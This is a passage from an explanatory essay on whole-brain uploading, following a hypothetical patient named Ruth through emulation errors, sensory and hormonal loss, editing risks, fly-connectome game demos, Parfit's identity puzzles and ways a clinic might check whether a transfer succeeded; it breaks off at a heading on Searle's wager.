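The reassuring result for scattered errors depends heavily on memories being redundant. If a memory needed only 10 synapses and all of them had to be right, the chance of damage would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, and Ruth would lose almost a tenth of her memories to scattered errors. There is some evidence of redundancy. McKenzie and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers cut whole branches off neurons in the visual cortex, destroying thousands of synapses, and the neurons still responded to lines at the same angles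 as before. But recognising the angle of a line is much simpler than remembering a wedding, and nobody knows how redundant such memories are.

Real memories probably also share synapses, so a concentrated error might weaken many memories without erasing any completely. Ruth could find that everything she remembered about her mother had become vague.

Errors can also be systematic, repeated in every cell of one type throughout the brain. Shiu and colleagues tested two such errors. When they made every synapse in the model 30% weaker and increased the sensory input to compensate, its accuracy fell only from 91% to 85%. They then reversed the assumption that glutamate, a signalling chemical used by about a quarter of the fly's neurons, inhibits other neurons. Bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and false alarms in the test of 106 cell types rose from 1% to 16%.

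Changing every synapse did less harm than getting the sign wrong for a quarter of the neurons. If the clinic made a similar mistake about one type of human neuron, it could trace every fibre in Ruth's brain correctly and still give her upload the wrong reactions. Proofreading the map would not reveal the mistake, because each neuron would be connected to the right neighbours.

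## How an uploaded mind could change after the transfer

Even if the clinic avoids all these mistakes and the upload it starts on Monday matches Ruth's mind in every detail, it could be a different sort of mind by Friday. Ruth would also have changed if she had never been scanned, so change alone is not distortion. The worrying changes are those that come from living as an upload, without her old body, on somebody else's computer and perhaps for far longer than anyone has lived.

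### Goggles, gloves and hormones

An upload would see, hear and feel only what the clinic fed into the model. The Conversation's *Silicon soul* quotes the philosopher Andy Clark, who thinks a mind is primarily an organ for controlling a body, and adds that sensors cover the human body. Nobody has disconnected all of these sensors in a conscious person, but psychologists have greatly reduced what volunteers could see, hear and touch.

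For *Effects of Decreased Variation in the Sensory Environment*, Bexton, Heron and Scott (1954) paid 22 students $20 a day to lie on a bed in a lit cubicle, wearing translucent goggles, gloves and cardboard cuffs. The students got up only for meals and the toilet, and few lasted more than three days. All 14 who gave detailed reports of what they saw described at least dots, lines or simple patterns, and three saw whole scenes, including a procession of squirrels carrying sacks across a snowfield. For *Visual Hallucinations During Prolonged Blindfolding in Sighted Subjects*, Merabet and colleagues (2004) blindfolded 13 people for five days. Ten of them hallucinated but knew that what they saw was not real.

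These were healthy brains, so a perfect copy of Ruth's brain might hallucinate in similar conditions without any fault in the copy.

Some of the effects of sensory deprivation probably came from what volunteers expected. Orne and Scheibe (1964), in *The Contribution of Nondeprivation Factors in the Production of Sensory Deprivation Effects*, put 20 people, one at a time, in an ordinary, well-lit room for four hours. Ten of them first signed a release form and saw a tray of emergency drugs and a panic button. They showed more symptoms of deprivation than the others, although nobody had been deprived of anything. If a clinic warned Ruth that she might go mad in the computer, the warning could make her first days after the transfer worse.

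Nobody knows how a year without any input would affect an upload. Student volunteers in sensory deprivation experiments could still feel themselves breathing, and they could go home. An upload might be unable to do either, though the clinic could pause it, which is impossible with a human volunteer.

Poor sensory input is less alarming than none. A cochlear implant does the work of several thousand sensory cells in the ear with about twenty electrodes, and many deaf adults who receive one learn to follow speech. Losing control of the body is also more bearable than most people imagine. *A Survey on Self-Assessed Well-Being in a Cohort of Chronic Locked-In Syndrome Patients* (Bruno et al., 2011) covered people who were conscious but almost completely paralysed. Of the 65 who gave usable answers, 47 said they were happy and 18 said they were unhappy. Happy people may have been more willing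 to reply, and all the respondents still had living bodies that they could feel.

Those bodies also supplied hormones, which an upload would lack unless somebody modelled them. There is plenty of evidence that hormones affect the mind. An underactive thyroid can make people slow and depressed, and replacing the hormone usually helps. Prednisone acts like the stress hormone cortisol. The Boston Collaborative Drug Surveillance Program (1972), in *Acute Adverse Reactions to Prednisone in Relation to Dosage*, found psychiatric reactions in 1.3% of hospital patients who took up to 40 milligrams a day and in 18.4% of those who took more than 80. The patients on high doses may have been sicker to begin with, but the difference is large.

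No patient has ever lost every hormone at once and survived, so nobody knows what Ruth would be like without any. The clinic could add variables for cortisol or thyroid hormone to the model, but it would have to decide how their levels rise and fall. If it kept cortisol at a steady, pleasant level, Ruth might never again feel properly frightened.

### Cells are not planks

In *The Cyborg Myth* (2026), Jaeger argues that no amount of added detail would be enough, because minds depend on the way living things are organised. The essay attacks the argument from gradual replacement, which Jaeger compares to the ship of Theseus. A plank has a fixed job, so a new plank can do it. A neuron grows and repairs itself in a soup of hormones and other signals, and what it does depends on its past and on the cells around it. Jaeger's argument runs roughly as follows:

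1. A machine part can replace a neuron only if engineers can specify everything the neuron does.
2. A living cell makes and maintains its own parts, and each of these processes depends on the others. Proteins, for instance, fold correctly only in the right chemical surroundings, and other folded proteins maintain those surroundings.
3. Because the cell keeps rebuilding the system that determines its behaviour, nobody can list in advance everything it might do.
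4. A computer runs rules that somebody supplied, on hardware that the software cannot rebuild.
5. So no program can be equivalent to a neuron, and an upload is only a simulation.

Jaeger allows that minds might exist in other materials, as long as those materials could also maintain and rebuild themselves.

The third step does not rule out a good approximation. Jaeger, following the biologist Robert Rosen, accepts that a program can simulate a cell's behaviour and denies only that it can capture every possible future. By Sandberg and Bostrom's standard, the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. Chalmers's argument also doesn't require neurons to communicate only by electrical spikes, though Jaeger assumes it does. If chemical signals matter, an equivalent replacement must handle them too.

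Jaeger's argument is more troubling for what happens after the transfer than for the transfer itself. Rules that describe Ruth's neurons well on the day of the scan might describe them badly twenty years later, because living neurons would have altered themselves in ways the rules leave out. Her emulation could begin as an accurate copy and slowly become something that no human brain would have become. No one knows whether this would happen, since no one has compared a brain with its emulation over any length of time.

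The bioethicist David Lawrence defends the opposite view in *Does a Mind Need a Body?* (McKeown and Lawrence, 2021), a debate in which he argued that it does not, though he admitted to doubts. Lawrence calls the body a "conduit", like a circuit in which a different alloy changes the resistance but the signal still gets through. On this view, a different body would colour Ruth's experiences, but she would still have them and they would still be hers. If a brain in a vat received the right electrical and chemical signals, it would not matter that they came through wires.

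Lawrence points out that people already adapt to new bodies. Someone who loses a hand is still the same person, and so is an adult whose body is very different from the one she had at two. In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a person's hidden hand while the person watches a rubber one, and soon the person feels the touch in the rubber hand. Snooker players feel the strike at the tip of the cue. Lawrence concludes that the particular body cannot be fundamental to the mind if a few minutes of stroking can change which hand seems to be yours.

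But the body can be adaptable without being unnecessary. The person with the rubber hand has always had a body, with a heartbeat and hormones. Alex McKeown, Lawrence's opponent, notices how much Lawrence concedes. Both agree that a mind has to be in something physical, so they mostly disagree about what to call a body. Prosthetics and tools give Lawrence good evidence that Ruth could get used to a different shape, but that evidence doesn't address Jaeger's worry about living tissue.

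An unfamiliar body could also move without much help from Ruth. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes an experiment in which Bing Wen Brunton and her team connected a model of a nematode worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body. The worm has about 300 neurons and no legs, but the fly walked after the team trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. If a clinic trained similar software to connect Ruth's upload to a robot, the software might supply much of her walk and her gestures. Her family could see graceful movements that came from the software rather than from Ruth.

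### Fast clocks and long lives

Running an upload faster or slower would not in itself change the mind, because the same inputs would produce the same thoughts whether the thinking took a second or a week. Problems arise when inputs arrive at a speed that doesn't match the upload's.

Andregg says uploads could run faster than real time. At a thousand times human speed, Ruth would wait almost 17 minutes for her husband to finish a one-second "good morning". A ten-minute call would take up a week of her life, so she would probably stop calling. If the clinic saved money by running her at a hundredth of normal speed, a newborn grandchild would start school about eighteen days after she first held him. No one has lived through anything like this, so how it would affect her character is conjecture. The effect would depend a great deal on whether she could talk to other uploads running at her speed.

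Speed also makes very long lives possible. The longest documented human life is 122 years, and people change a lot even over an ordinary lifetime. In *Personality Stability from Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, Mathew Harris and colleagues (2016) traced people in Scotland whose teachers had rated their characters in 1950. Among the 174 who took part again, the old ratings barely predicted the new ones. Part of the difference must come from the change of raters, because teachers rated the children, while the adults rated themselves and were also rated by a friend or relative they chose.

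Suppose, for illustration, that each year Ruth keeps 97% of whatever remains of the memories, aims and traits she had on the day of the scan. She would still resemble herself from one year to the next, but only half of those original features would remain after 23 years, about 5% after a century, and less than one part in ten trillion after a thousand years.

Lawrence quotes the philosopher John Harris on such "successive selves". A wants to become B, who will remember being A, and B wants to become C, who will remember being B but may have forgotten being A. Lawrence thinks this is no worse than forgetting what it was like to be a baby. But a baby has no plans that the adult could fail to carry out. Ruth wants to finish her book and loves her husband, and a later self like C might not care about either.

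Bernard Williams doubted that an endless life could be good even for someone who stayed the same. His essay on the Makropulos case discusses a character from a play who has taken an elixir and been 42 for three hundred years. She is bored and cold, and refuses to take any more. Williams thinks that if her character stays fixed, she will eventually have done everything that could interest a person like her. If it changes enough to bring new interests, she has little reason now to look forward to satisfying them. However, his example is fictional, and many people enjoy the same simple pleasures for decades. Someone could also edit out an upload's boredom, an option the woman in the play lacked.

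### Adjusting a mind from outside

Andregg promises that a successful upload will be "editable" and will also keep its original values, memories and relationships. Whether an edited upload could keep them depends on how well anyone can change one part of a mind without disturbing the rest.

The closest human evidence comes from deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease and some other conditions. Surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain, and a device under the skin sends them electrical pulses that doctors can adjust from outside. *Manipulation of Mental Competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a man with severe Parkinson's disease who could move again with stimulation but became manic. Without it he was calm but bedridden. His doctors switched it off so that he was competent to decide whether to continue the treatment, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric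 hospital.

Other patients changed less dramatically. *Neurosurgery in Parkinson Disease* (Schüpbach et al., 2006) reports interviews with 29 patients before the operation and again 18 to 24 months after it. Their movement had improved greatly, but some said they no longer felt like themselves. Seventeen of 24 couples had marital conflicts, and only 9 of the 16 patients who had been working went back to work. *Subjectively Perceived Personality and Mood Changes Associated with Subthalamic Stimulation* (Lewis et al., 2015) covers 27 patients followed for a year. Six of them thought their personality had changed, while 10 of the 23 caregivers asked thought the patient's had. Some patients may have changed without noticing, or their caregivers may have mistaken better health for a change in personality.

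*Deflating the "DBS Causes Personality Changes" Bubble* (Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen, 2018) argues that ethicists have relied far too heavily on such reports. The review covered more than 1,500 articles and found that claims about changed selves had become much more common while first-hand studies remained scarce. It does not deny that some patients change. The objection is a fair criticism of the interview studies, which had no comparison group, because Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it also affect mood and personality. It is weaker against the case of the manic patient, whose state changed when the doctors switched the stimulation on or off.

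An editor could change any simulated synapse in Ruth's upload, whereas an electrode affects one small region. It is speculative to assume that anyone would know which synapses to change. If her memories share synapses, removing her grief for her mother might also blur her memory of her mother's voice. If the edit went wrong, other people might notice before Ruth did.

Someone else could also change an uploaded mind. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) imagines a device hidden in a person's body that lets somebody else alter her moods, intelligence and personality by remote control, or kill her. He thinks emulations would be in a similar position. He cites Sandberg, who warns that anyone with access to the computer could erase, change or secretly copy them. He also cites the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who add that whoever runs a simulated world could return it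 to an earlier save point.

A dishonest clinic could use a save point to manipulate an uploaded person. Suppose the clinic wants Ruth, who has been uploaded, to sign over her savings, and there is a 2% chance that she will agree each time it asks. Whenever she refuses, the clinic restores her to the moment before the question and asks again. The chance that she agrees at least once in a hundred tries is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If she did agree, she would remember being asked once and saying yes, even though nobody had edited her character.

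Chomanski asks whether it could be right to put anyone in such a position. In his thought experiment, a genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a high chance of a decent life, but a man called Balthasar will control a device like the one above inside the child. Chomanski thinks it is permissible to accept the offer if everybody in Balthasar's world always acts justly, but not if they are selfish and cruel. The danger depends on how the people in control are likely to behave.

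That seems right about the danger, but even with a kind controller, Ruth depends on him staying kind. Chomanski agrees that it would be bad for an adult to live indefinitely at somebody's mercy, as a small child does. He also points out that adults usually choose their dependence, as airline passengers do, while an emulation cannot agree to anything before it exists. Ruth signed a form, so the upload chose this life if it is Ruth, but not if it is someone new.

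### A fly in a shooting game

Outsiders have already used a copy of one animal's wiring for their own purposes. Three days after the map of the male fruit fly's wiring came out, the software engineer Alex Wormuth announced that he was training a simulation based on it to play the shooting game *Doom*, according to Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026).

According to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026), Wormuth's program turned the brightness of each frame into signals for 3,335 simulated visual neurons and the colour into signals for another 811. Activity spread through the network, and the program translated some of it into turning, moving forward and shooting. Whenever the character was hurt, the program stimulated two dopamine cells called PPL101 as a penalty. PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* adds that this changed the strength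 of almost 4,200 connections in the mushroom body, which real flies use to form conditioned reflexes.

The penalty did not make the fly a better player, and its character was still dying after thousands of rounds. Wormuth warned that there was no evidence yet that the model was learning to survive longer, and an earlier version had failed tests of conditioning.

Others joined in quickly. Jessica Paquette's simulated fly made Mario jump into walls. Wormuth gave another simulated fly $100 to trade bitcoin. Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026) reports that a profit activated 15 reward neurons and a loss activated two neurons that respond to unpleasant stimuli. After a day the fly was a dollar ahead. Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, counted hundreds of such demonstrations by late September. He noticed that one required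 users to bring their own copy of the Mario game because of Nintendo's rights, but that the fly had no comparable rights over its connectome.

Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, thinks the games confirm that the map is useful, because a copied brain took in data and produced decisions. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at how the demonstrations worked and was less impressed. The fly in the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had been trained heavily on one song, could not play others and made little use of what it saw. In some other projects, programmers had added so much trainable software that the fly's wiring hardly mattered. Mineault says most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement.

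The programmers had complete control over what the simulated fly sensed and what counted as a punishment, and they could restart it as often as they liked. They needed no permission, since the map's licence allowed free reuse. But they could not make the fly do what they wanted. Someone who stole Ruth's file might be in the same position, able to hurt or confuse her long before anyone could give her a different personality.

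None of this is evidence that a fly suffered. Wormuth called the pulse "reinforcement", but it only altered numbers in a model. The model showed no sign of learning to avoid damage, so the pulse did not work as punishment does in a living fly. Mineault and Qubit both say the simulations are not conscious, which goes a little further than the evidence, because there is no agreed test for consciousness. Andregg says nobody knows what his own company's fly experiences. A game score could not settle the question either way. Webb also thinks the fly's connectome is unlikely to be sentient, but he worries that people who get used to treating a fly's brain as a toy may do the same with a map of a cat's or a human baby's brain.

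### From Ruth to Greta Garbo

All these changes could add up until it was doubtful whether Ruth was still there. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit uses the Combined Spectrum, a series of possible operations on himself, to ask how much change a person can survive. In the first operation, surgeons change nothing. In each later one, they replace slightly more of his cells, so the person who wakes up is slightly less like Parfit in body and mind and slightly more like the film star Greta Garbo at thirty. In the last, they destroy him and build a replica of Garbo from new matter.

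The spectrum changes body and mind together for a reason. If only the mind changed, a defender of the biological view could say that Parfit survived every operation. If only the body changed, a defender of the psychological view could say the same. Neither reply is available when nothing of Parfit is left at the far end. His argument then runs:

1. The person who wakes up after the first operation is Parfit.
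2. The person who wakes up after the last is not.
3. So either there is a sharp line somewhere in the row, or in some cases there is no definite answer.
4. A sharp line would mean that replacing a few more cells made the difference between life and death, although nothing could explain why the line was there and no evidence could reveal it.
5. So in some cases there is probably no definite answer.

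Someone who believes in souls can accept a hidden line, and Parfit has no proof that they are wrong.

Parfit's series of cases could be carried out on an upload without surgeons. A clinic with good enough editing software could blend Ruth's file with a stranger's in any proportion. If Parfit is right, looking for the exact percentage at which she dies would be a mistake, and Cerullo's threshold of one half would be a convention, like the legal age of adulthood.

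Over a thousand years, each stage of Ruth's mind would produce the one after it, unlike the operations in Parfit's spectrum, which are alternatives to one another. The overlapping chain that psychological theories require would therefore never break. On those theories, she could still be alive at the end with none of her present memories. If psychological connections matter in themselves, as Parfit thinks, that kind of survival might be worth very little to her now.

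Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, tested which changes ordinary people think a person survives. They asked 290 Americans to imagine that a scientist had kidnapped someone close to them and swapped that person's brain with a stranger's. In one version, both patients then thought and acted as they had before. In the others, both lost all their memories or both lost their moral conscience. Participants said which patient, if either, was really the person close to them, and which they would save if there was medicine for only one. In a second study, 288 people chose which patient to take home and care for.

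| What the patients lost | "Neither is my partner", study 1 | Would save neither, study 1 | "Neither is my partner", study 2 | Would care for neither, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 7% | 26% | 16% |
| All memories | 32% | 5% | 31% | 28% |
| Moral conscience | 40% | 23% | 33% | 32% |

In the first study, 40% said that neither patient was their partner after the loss of conscience, compared with 18% when nothing had changed. This fits earlier research in which people thought that losing moral traits changed a person more than losing memories. But the second study used the same question and the same operation, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Everett and colleagues could not explain why the results differed. Even in the first study, 51% still picked the patient with their partner's brain after the loss of conscience.

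The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom object that people in such studies are judging how similar someone is to his former self, and that nobody thinks a man who loses his conscience literally becomes someone else. Everett and colleagues answer that participants also felt less duty to the changed patient, which would be odd if they still believed it was the same person. In their first study, however, 32% of participants said after total memory loss was described that neither patient was their partner, yet only 5% would have saved neither. This weakens their answer, because it suggests that people's sense of duty doesn't depend only on who they think someone is. Ruth's husband might believe that an upload that had lost its conscience was still Ruth, but refuse to live with it because it frightened him.

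## Can anyone check whether a transfer succeeded?

Suppose a clinic destroys Ruth's brain while scanning it, and the upload wakes up cheerful and asks for her husband. He wants to know whether the procedure worked. He may be asking whether the upload has Ruth's memories, character and abilities, whether it feels anything, or whether it is Ruth. Evidence that answers one of these questions may be useless for another.

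| What the clinic looks at | Is the upload accurate? | Is it conscious? | Is it Ruth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its statement that it is Ruth | Slight evidence, since a denial would suggest a fault | Disputed | Almost no evidence |
| Its memories, tastes and skills | Good evidence about whatever the clinic tests | Disputed | Serious failures count against it on psychological views |
| The activity of its simulated neurons | The most detailed evidence | Good evidence if functionalism is true | Serious failures count against it on psychological views |
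| The record of how the clinic made it | Indirect evidence | No evidence | Good evidence for people who already accept a theory of identity |
| Whether Ruth's body is alive | No evidence | No evidence | Decisive on biological views |

The clinic can find out whether the upload meets a theory's conditions for being Ruth, but not whether the theory is right. A biological theorist only has to look at the body. A psychological theorist will measure the upload's accuracy and read the clinic's records, because its memories have to come from Ruth and not from a lucky guess. Someone who accepts Nozick's theory will ask how many copies the clinic started. Sandberg and Bostrom think even an exact material copy of a brain might fail to continue the original person, though it should pass every other test on their list.

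### "I am still me"

Asking the upload wouldn't tell Ruth's husband whether she had survived. An accurate upload would sincerely say "I am still me" whether or not Ruth had died, because its answer comes from a model of her brain, and the model is the same in either case. If the clinic had scanned her without harming her, the upload would have given the same answer while Ruth was alive next door.

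Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. Let R be the hypothesis that the upload is Ruth, and S its statement that it is:

P(R | S) = P(S | R) × P(R) / [P(S | R) × P(R) + P(S | not R) × P(not R)]

Suppose her husband starts with a probability of 0.4 that the upload is Ruth, and thinks an accurate upload has a 99% chance of making the statement either way. Then:

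P(R | S) = (0.99 × 0.4) / (0.99 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.6) = 0.4

The 0.99s cancel because they are the same under both hypotheses, as any other shared figure would. Even if he heard the upload say it every day for a year, his probability should still be 0.4.

The statement does carry a little information if the upload might be inaccurate. Suppose he splits his remaining 0.6 probability between 0.5 for an accurate copy who is not Ruth and 0.1 for a botched copy with so little of her mind that it would claim to be her only 20% of the time. The statement makes a botched copy less likely, so the probability that the upload is Ruth rises from 0.4 to 0.43. Even proof that the clinic had not botched the copy would raise it only to 0.4/0.9, or 0.44.

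One of the biostasis practitioners surveyed by McKenzie and colleagues applied the same reasoning to people's opinions about uploading. A faithful emulation of an enthusiast "would continue to express enthusiasm about it by definition of faithful emulation", while someone with philosophical doubts would probably wake up uneasy unless they had already accepted the idea. The upload's opinion about whether Ruth survived therefore mostly reflects what Ruth thought beforehand. If she had been an enthusiast and the upload was horrified, the clinic should look for a fault.

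Ruth couldn't find out whether a transfer had succeeded by undergoing it herself. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit considers offering to have half of his brain and body replaced and then reporting what happened. He points out that his report would be worthless as evidence, because a mere replica would also believe that he was Parfit. Ruth won't be there to notice if she doesn't survive, and even if she does, she will have no evidence that a replica would lack.

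None of this suggests that Ruth has died. The upload's testimony isn't evidence either way, so her husband has to base his estimate of 0.4 on arguments about what identity is.

Parfit would say that anyone who knew all the facts about Ruth's physical and psychological continuity would know everything that had happened to her, and could only wonder how to describe it. Similarly, someone who knows that several trees grow together on a hill, and then learns that people call such a group a copse, has learned something about language but nothing more about the trees. On this view the clinic isn't missing an instrument, but Parfit doesn't extend the view to consciousness, so Ruth's husband would first need to know whether the upload feels anything.

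### Questions with sealed answers

The upload's statements are much more useful as evidence of accuracy. Before the scan, Ruth could write answers to several hundred questions that only she could answer, play some pieces on the piano, and make a long series of choices between holidays, meals and bets. Afterwards the clinic would give the upload the same tests.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the upload has kept her memory of the name of a neighbour's dog. If it has, it will give the right name 90% of the time, and if it hasn't, it will guess correctly 5% of the time. One correct answer then raises the probability that the memory survived from 50% to about 95%. The answer is informative because the two hypotheses predict different answers, which they didn't when the upload said who it was.

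Ruth should take the tests twice before the scan, because people are inconsistent. If she repeats 85% of her own choices a week later, an upload that repeats 84% of them shows no sign of changed preferences. Larger differences would still need interpreting, since the new hands could be why the upload plays the piano clumsily, and an upload that is no longer in pain may have good reasons to want different things than Ruth did when she was dying.

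Tests like these can miss a lot. If the transfer erased 1% of Ruth's memories and the clinic asked about 200 chosen at random, it would have a 13% chance of finding nothing wrong. The questions also can't be a random sample, because Ruth can only write down what she happens to recall. Writing those memories down refreshes them shortly before the scan, so the clinic would be testing some of her best-preserved ones.

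Invented memories are harder to detect than missing ones. If software filled a damaged region with typical connections, the upload might sincerely describe, in detail, events from an afternoon in 1962 that never happened. Nobody else remembers that afternoon, and the original brain is no longer there to check. The clinic could mix in questions about events it had made up and count how often the upload "remembered" them. Living people also "remember" invented events, so the clinic would again need Ruth's own score for comparison.

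Rare failures may not appear during observation. A fit of rage that occurs on average once in a thousand days has only about a 3% chance of appearing in a given month.

Sandberg and Bostrom describe a personalised version of the Turing test, in which people who know someone well try to tell whether replies come from that person or from the emulation. Ruth's family would notice a changed sense of humour before any questionnaire revealed it. But they mainly know what she said and did in their company, and a good imitation based on her letters and recordings would reproduce the same behaviour. They may also badly want the upload to pass.

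### Looking inside the model

The Carboncopies Foundation argues that validating an emulation means checking how closely its inner workings correspond to those of the brain, rather than how well it performs a task. In its comparison, watching a clock face for an hour does not reveal whether there are gears behind it or a display fed with a list of times. Eon's virtual fly, whose body already contained the movements for walking, showed how easily good behaviour can hide a poor brain model. Behaviour could also miss differences between Ruth and her upload because she never says or acts on most of what she thinks. The upload could sit quietly in a chair for hours while thinking differently from her.

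One check is to compare the model with recordings of the living brain. Researchers fit the model to part of a recording and test whether it predicts the rest. Without this test, a flexible model might reproduce the data it was fitted to while working quite differently from the brain. BrainGenix, a division of the Carboncopies Foundation, proposes measuring how well the firing of simulated neurons correlates with that of the originals, and whether the whole system responds like the original brain to various stimuli and in different brain states.

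An emulation can match a brain's activity without reproducing what causes it. Suppose neurons A and B both fire whenever a light comes on. A may make B fire, or a third neuron may drive them both, and a recording of A and B would look the same either way. If researchers silence A and B stops firing, the first explanation is probably right, and if B keeps firing, it is wrong. An emulation should respond to such interventions as the brain does. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want developers to test emulations on controlled interventions and on behaviour in a body, as well as on predicting activity. They report that the field has no standard criteria for these tests.

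Another approach is to test reconstruction methods on a simulated brain whose structure is already known. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested growing a simulated network of neurons, cutting it into virtual slices, and checking whether a method could recover the original. The Carboncopies Foundation now runs a similar challenge, in which entrants receive simulated brain data and try to build a working copy. The organisers test whether the copy performs the same function and list the changes needed to correct its wiring. Carboncopies' *Meaningful operations in core neuronal circuits* describes a practice example with only seven neurons, whose output fires when exactly one of two inputs receives a signal.

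No real brain has such a complete answer key. But the organisers acknowledge that some of their assumptions about how neurons encode information are almost certainly wrong. A method could score perfectly on the artificial tissue and then fail on Ruth because her brain relies on something nobody thought to include.

The clinic will also have very little to compare Ruth's upload with. It cannot record from or stimulate a brain once it has been sliced, so it must collect all its data while she is alive. Recordings of single neurons in people come from clinical settings and cover very small regions. If the clinic uses any of its data to build the upload, it cannot also use them as an independent test. At best, it could show that the upload matched a tiny part of her brain and assume that the rest was equally accurate.

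### Asking the patient halfway through

If the upload's inner workings matched Ruth's, a functionalist would have excellent evidence that it was conscious, but a biological theorist could accept every measurement and still think it felt nothing. As Chalmers says, nobody has a "consciousness meter" that could show which of them was right.

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed the Chip Test, which she hopes will satisfy people on both sides. Doctors temporarily suppress one small region of a patient's brain and let a chip take over that region's work. The patient then examines her experience. If part of it is missing, she tells the doctors and they stop. If nothing has changed, they move on to another region, until chips have replaced the whole brain.

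In *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) object that Schneider's test has an "audience problem". People who trust a finished upload when it says it is conscious don't need the test, and people who distrust it have no good reason to trust a patient who is 60% or 90% silicon. Chalmers's fading qualia argument has the same problem.

The objection is a convincing reason to doubt a favourable result, but an unfavourable result would still be useful. If Ruth said that the left half of the room had vanished, the doctors would know that something was wrong, though the cause might be a loose connection rather than a limitation of silicon. Udell and Schwitzgebel also think the test could reveal differences in how a chip works that are hard to see from outside.

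Schneider devised another test with Edwin Turner, which checks whether a machine can talk sensibly about ideas such as life after death or swapping bodies. It works only if the machine has not learned from people how to discuss consciousness. Ruth's upload would remember seventy-four years of such conversations, so the test would not work on it.

### What a mouse could show

Animal trials would avoid one of the clinic's difficulties, because researchers can decide what an animal learns. Suppose they train each of 20 mice to turn left or right in a maze, choosing the direction by coin toss. A second team, which doesn't know which way each mouse was trained, scans the brains and builds the emulations. If the emulations turned at random, the chance that all 20 would match the original mice's training is one in 1,048,576.

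Nobody can run the maze trial yet, but it would be far better evidence than anyone now has that a scan can preserve an individual's memories. McKenzie and colleagues asked practitioners which measurements would make them more than 95% confident that a preserved brain still held most of its long-term memories and the information critical to personal identity. Of the 21 who answered, 17 chose the ability to trace connections between neurons, while four said no indirect measure would convince them. One respondent first wanted experiments showing that preserved connections go together with preserved memories in mammals, and the maze trial would be such an experiment.

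Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, in which researchers have the best chance of measuring wiring, activity and responses to stimulation in the same individual. Such combined data are exceptionally rare. Even complete success in animals would leave some human abilities untested, such as whether an upload still understands a promise it made to its sister.

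An emulated mouse that turns left has kept what the original mouse learned, but it would turn left just as reliably if the original had died and the emulation were a new animal. The same is true of an emulated dog that greets its owner as the original did. A thousand successful trials would make Ruth's husband less worried about a botched copy, which could raise his probability that the upload is Ruth from 0.4 to 0.44 at most. A biological theorist could learn slightly more from animals. If a mouse's body went on living normally while engineers gradually replaced its brain, that would be some reason to think a human organism could survive the same treatment.

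### When the neighbours are uploads

Chalmers expects the doubts to fade once people live with uploads. He predicts that people who already trust friends and relatives with partly silicon brains will come to trust full uploads too. He grants that everyone might be turning into zombies, beings that act like us but feel nothing, but he thinks that in practice the worry will seem like suspecting that people of another ethnicity or gender are zombies. He also expects the belief that gradual uploading kills people to come to seem "faintly ridiculous".

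But however many families became convinced, their conviction would not be additional evidence that silicon can feel, because it would come entirely from the uploads' behaviour, which would be the same if the uploads felt nothing.

Chalmers's comparison with ethnicity and gender is also weaker than it looks. People of every ethnicity and gender have the same kind of brain, which is an excellent reason to think that they are all conscious. Partial uploads have a different kind of brain, and biological theorists think that difference matters to consciousness. The comparison works better as a warning, because people who wrongly decided that uploads felt nothing could treat them very cruelly.

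Agreement among the uploads that they had survived would be no more informative. The first people to upload would presumably be enthusiasts, and accurate copies of them would share their enthusiasm. If 95% of uploads told a pollster that they had survived, this might show only that 95% of the people who signed up had expected to survive. The poll also could not include anyone who had died in the process.

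Normal behaviour could still be some evidence of consciousness. In an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, a mule painted with stripes looks just like a zebra. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) points out that looking like a zebra can still raise the probability that an animal is one. Similarly, someone might think that the most likely way to imitate a conscious being well is to be conscious. Suppose Ruth's husband thinks there is a 40% chance that silicon can support consciousness. He thinks engineers have a 90% chance of building a normally behaving upload if it can, but only a 60% chance if it can't, because a brain without feelings might go wrong in ways nobody could fix. When they succeed, his 40% should rise to (0.4 × 0.9)/(0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6), or 50%.

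Sandberg and Bostrom go further, saying that enough apparent success would be persuasive evidence that the same mental states can occur in different materials. The strength of this evidence depends on how surprising the success would be if uploads felt nothing. A biological theorist who always expected chips to copy everything neurons do except produce feeling has no reason to be surprised and can keep their estimate at 0.4.

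A similar argument for identity is hard to construct, because almost no theory implies that an upload would behave worse if it were somebody new. The exception is the belief that souls do some of the brain's work, which implies that an upload without a soul should malfunction. But if the upload worked perfectly, nobody could tell whether Ruth's soul had moved to the computer or a new soul had arrived.

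Parfit's view gives Chalmers's prediction more support on the question of identity. If nothing remains to be discovered once all the other facts are known, a society that keeps calling uploads by their old names is choosing one of the available descriptions, not overlooking a fact, and Ruth's husband can reasonably do the same. But he can't settle whether the upload is in pain when it complains of a headache by choosing a description.

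## Whether the risk is worth taking, and how it could be reduced

Ruth has to decide whether to let the clinic slice her brain while philosophers still disagree about consciousness and identity. Nobody knows whether she would survive, and nobody will be able to confirm the answer afterwards. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that this uncertainty is reason enough for most people to refuse, even if they are fairly confident that uploading works.

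### Searle's wager

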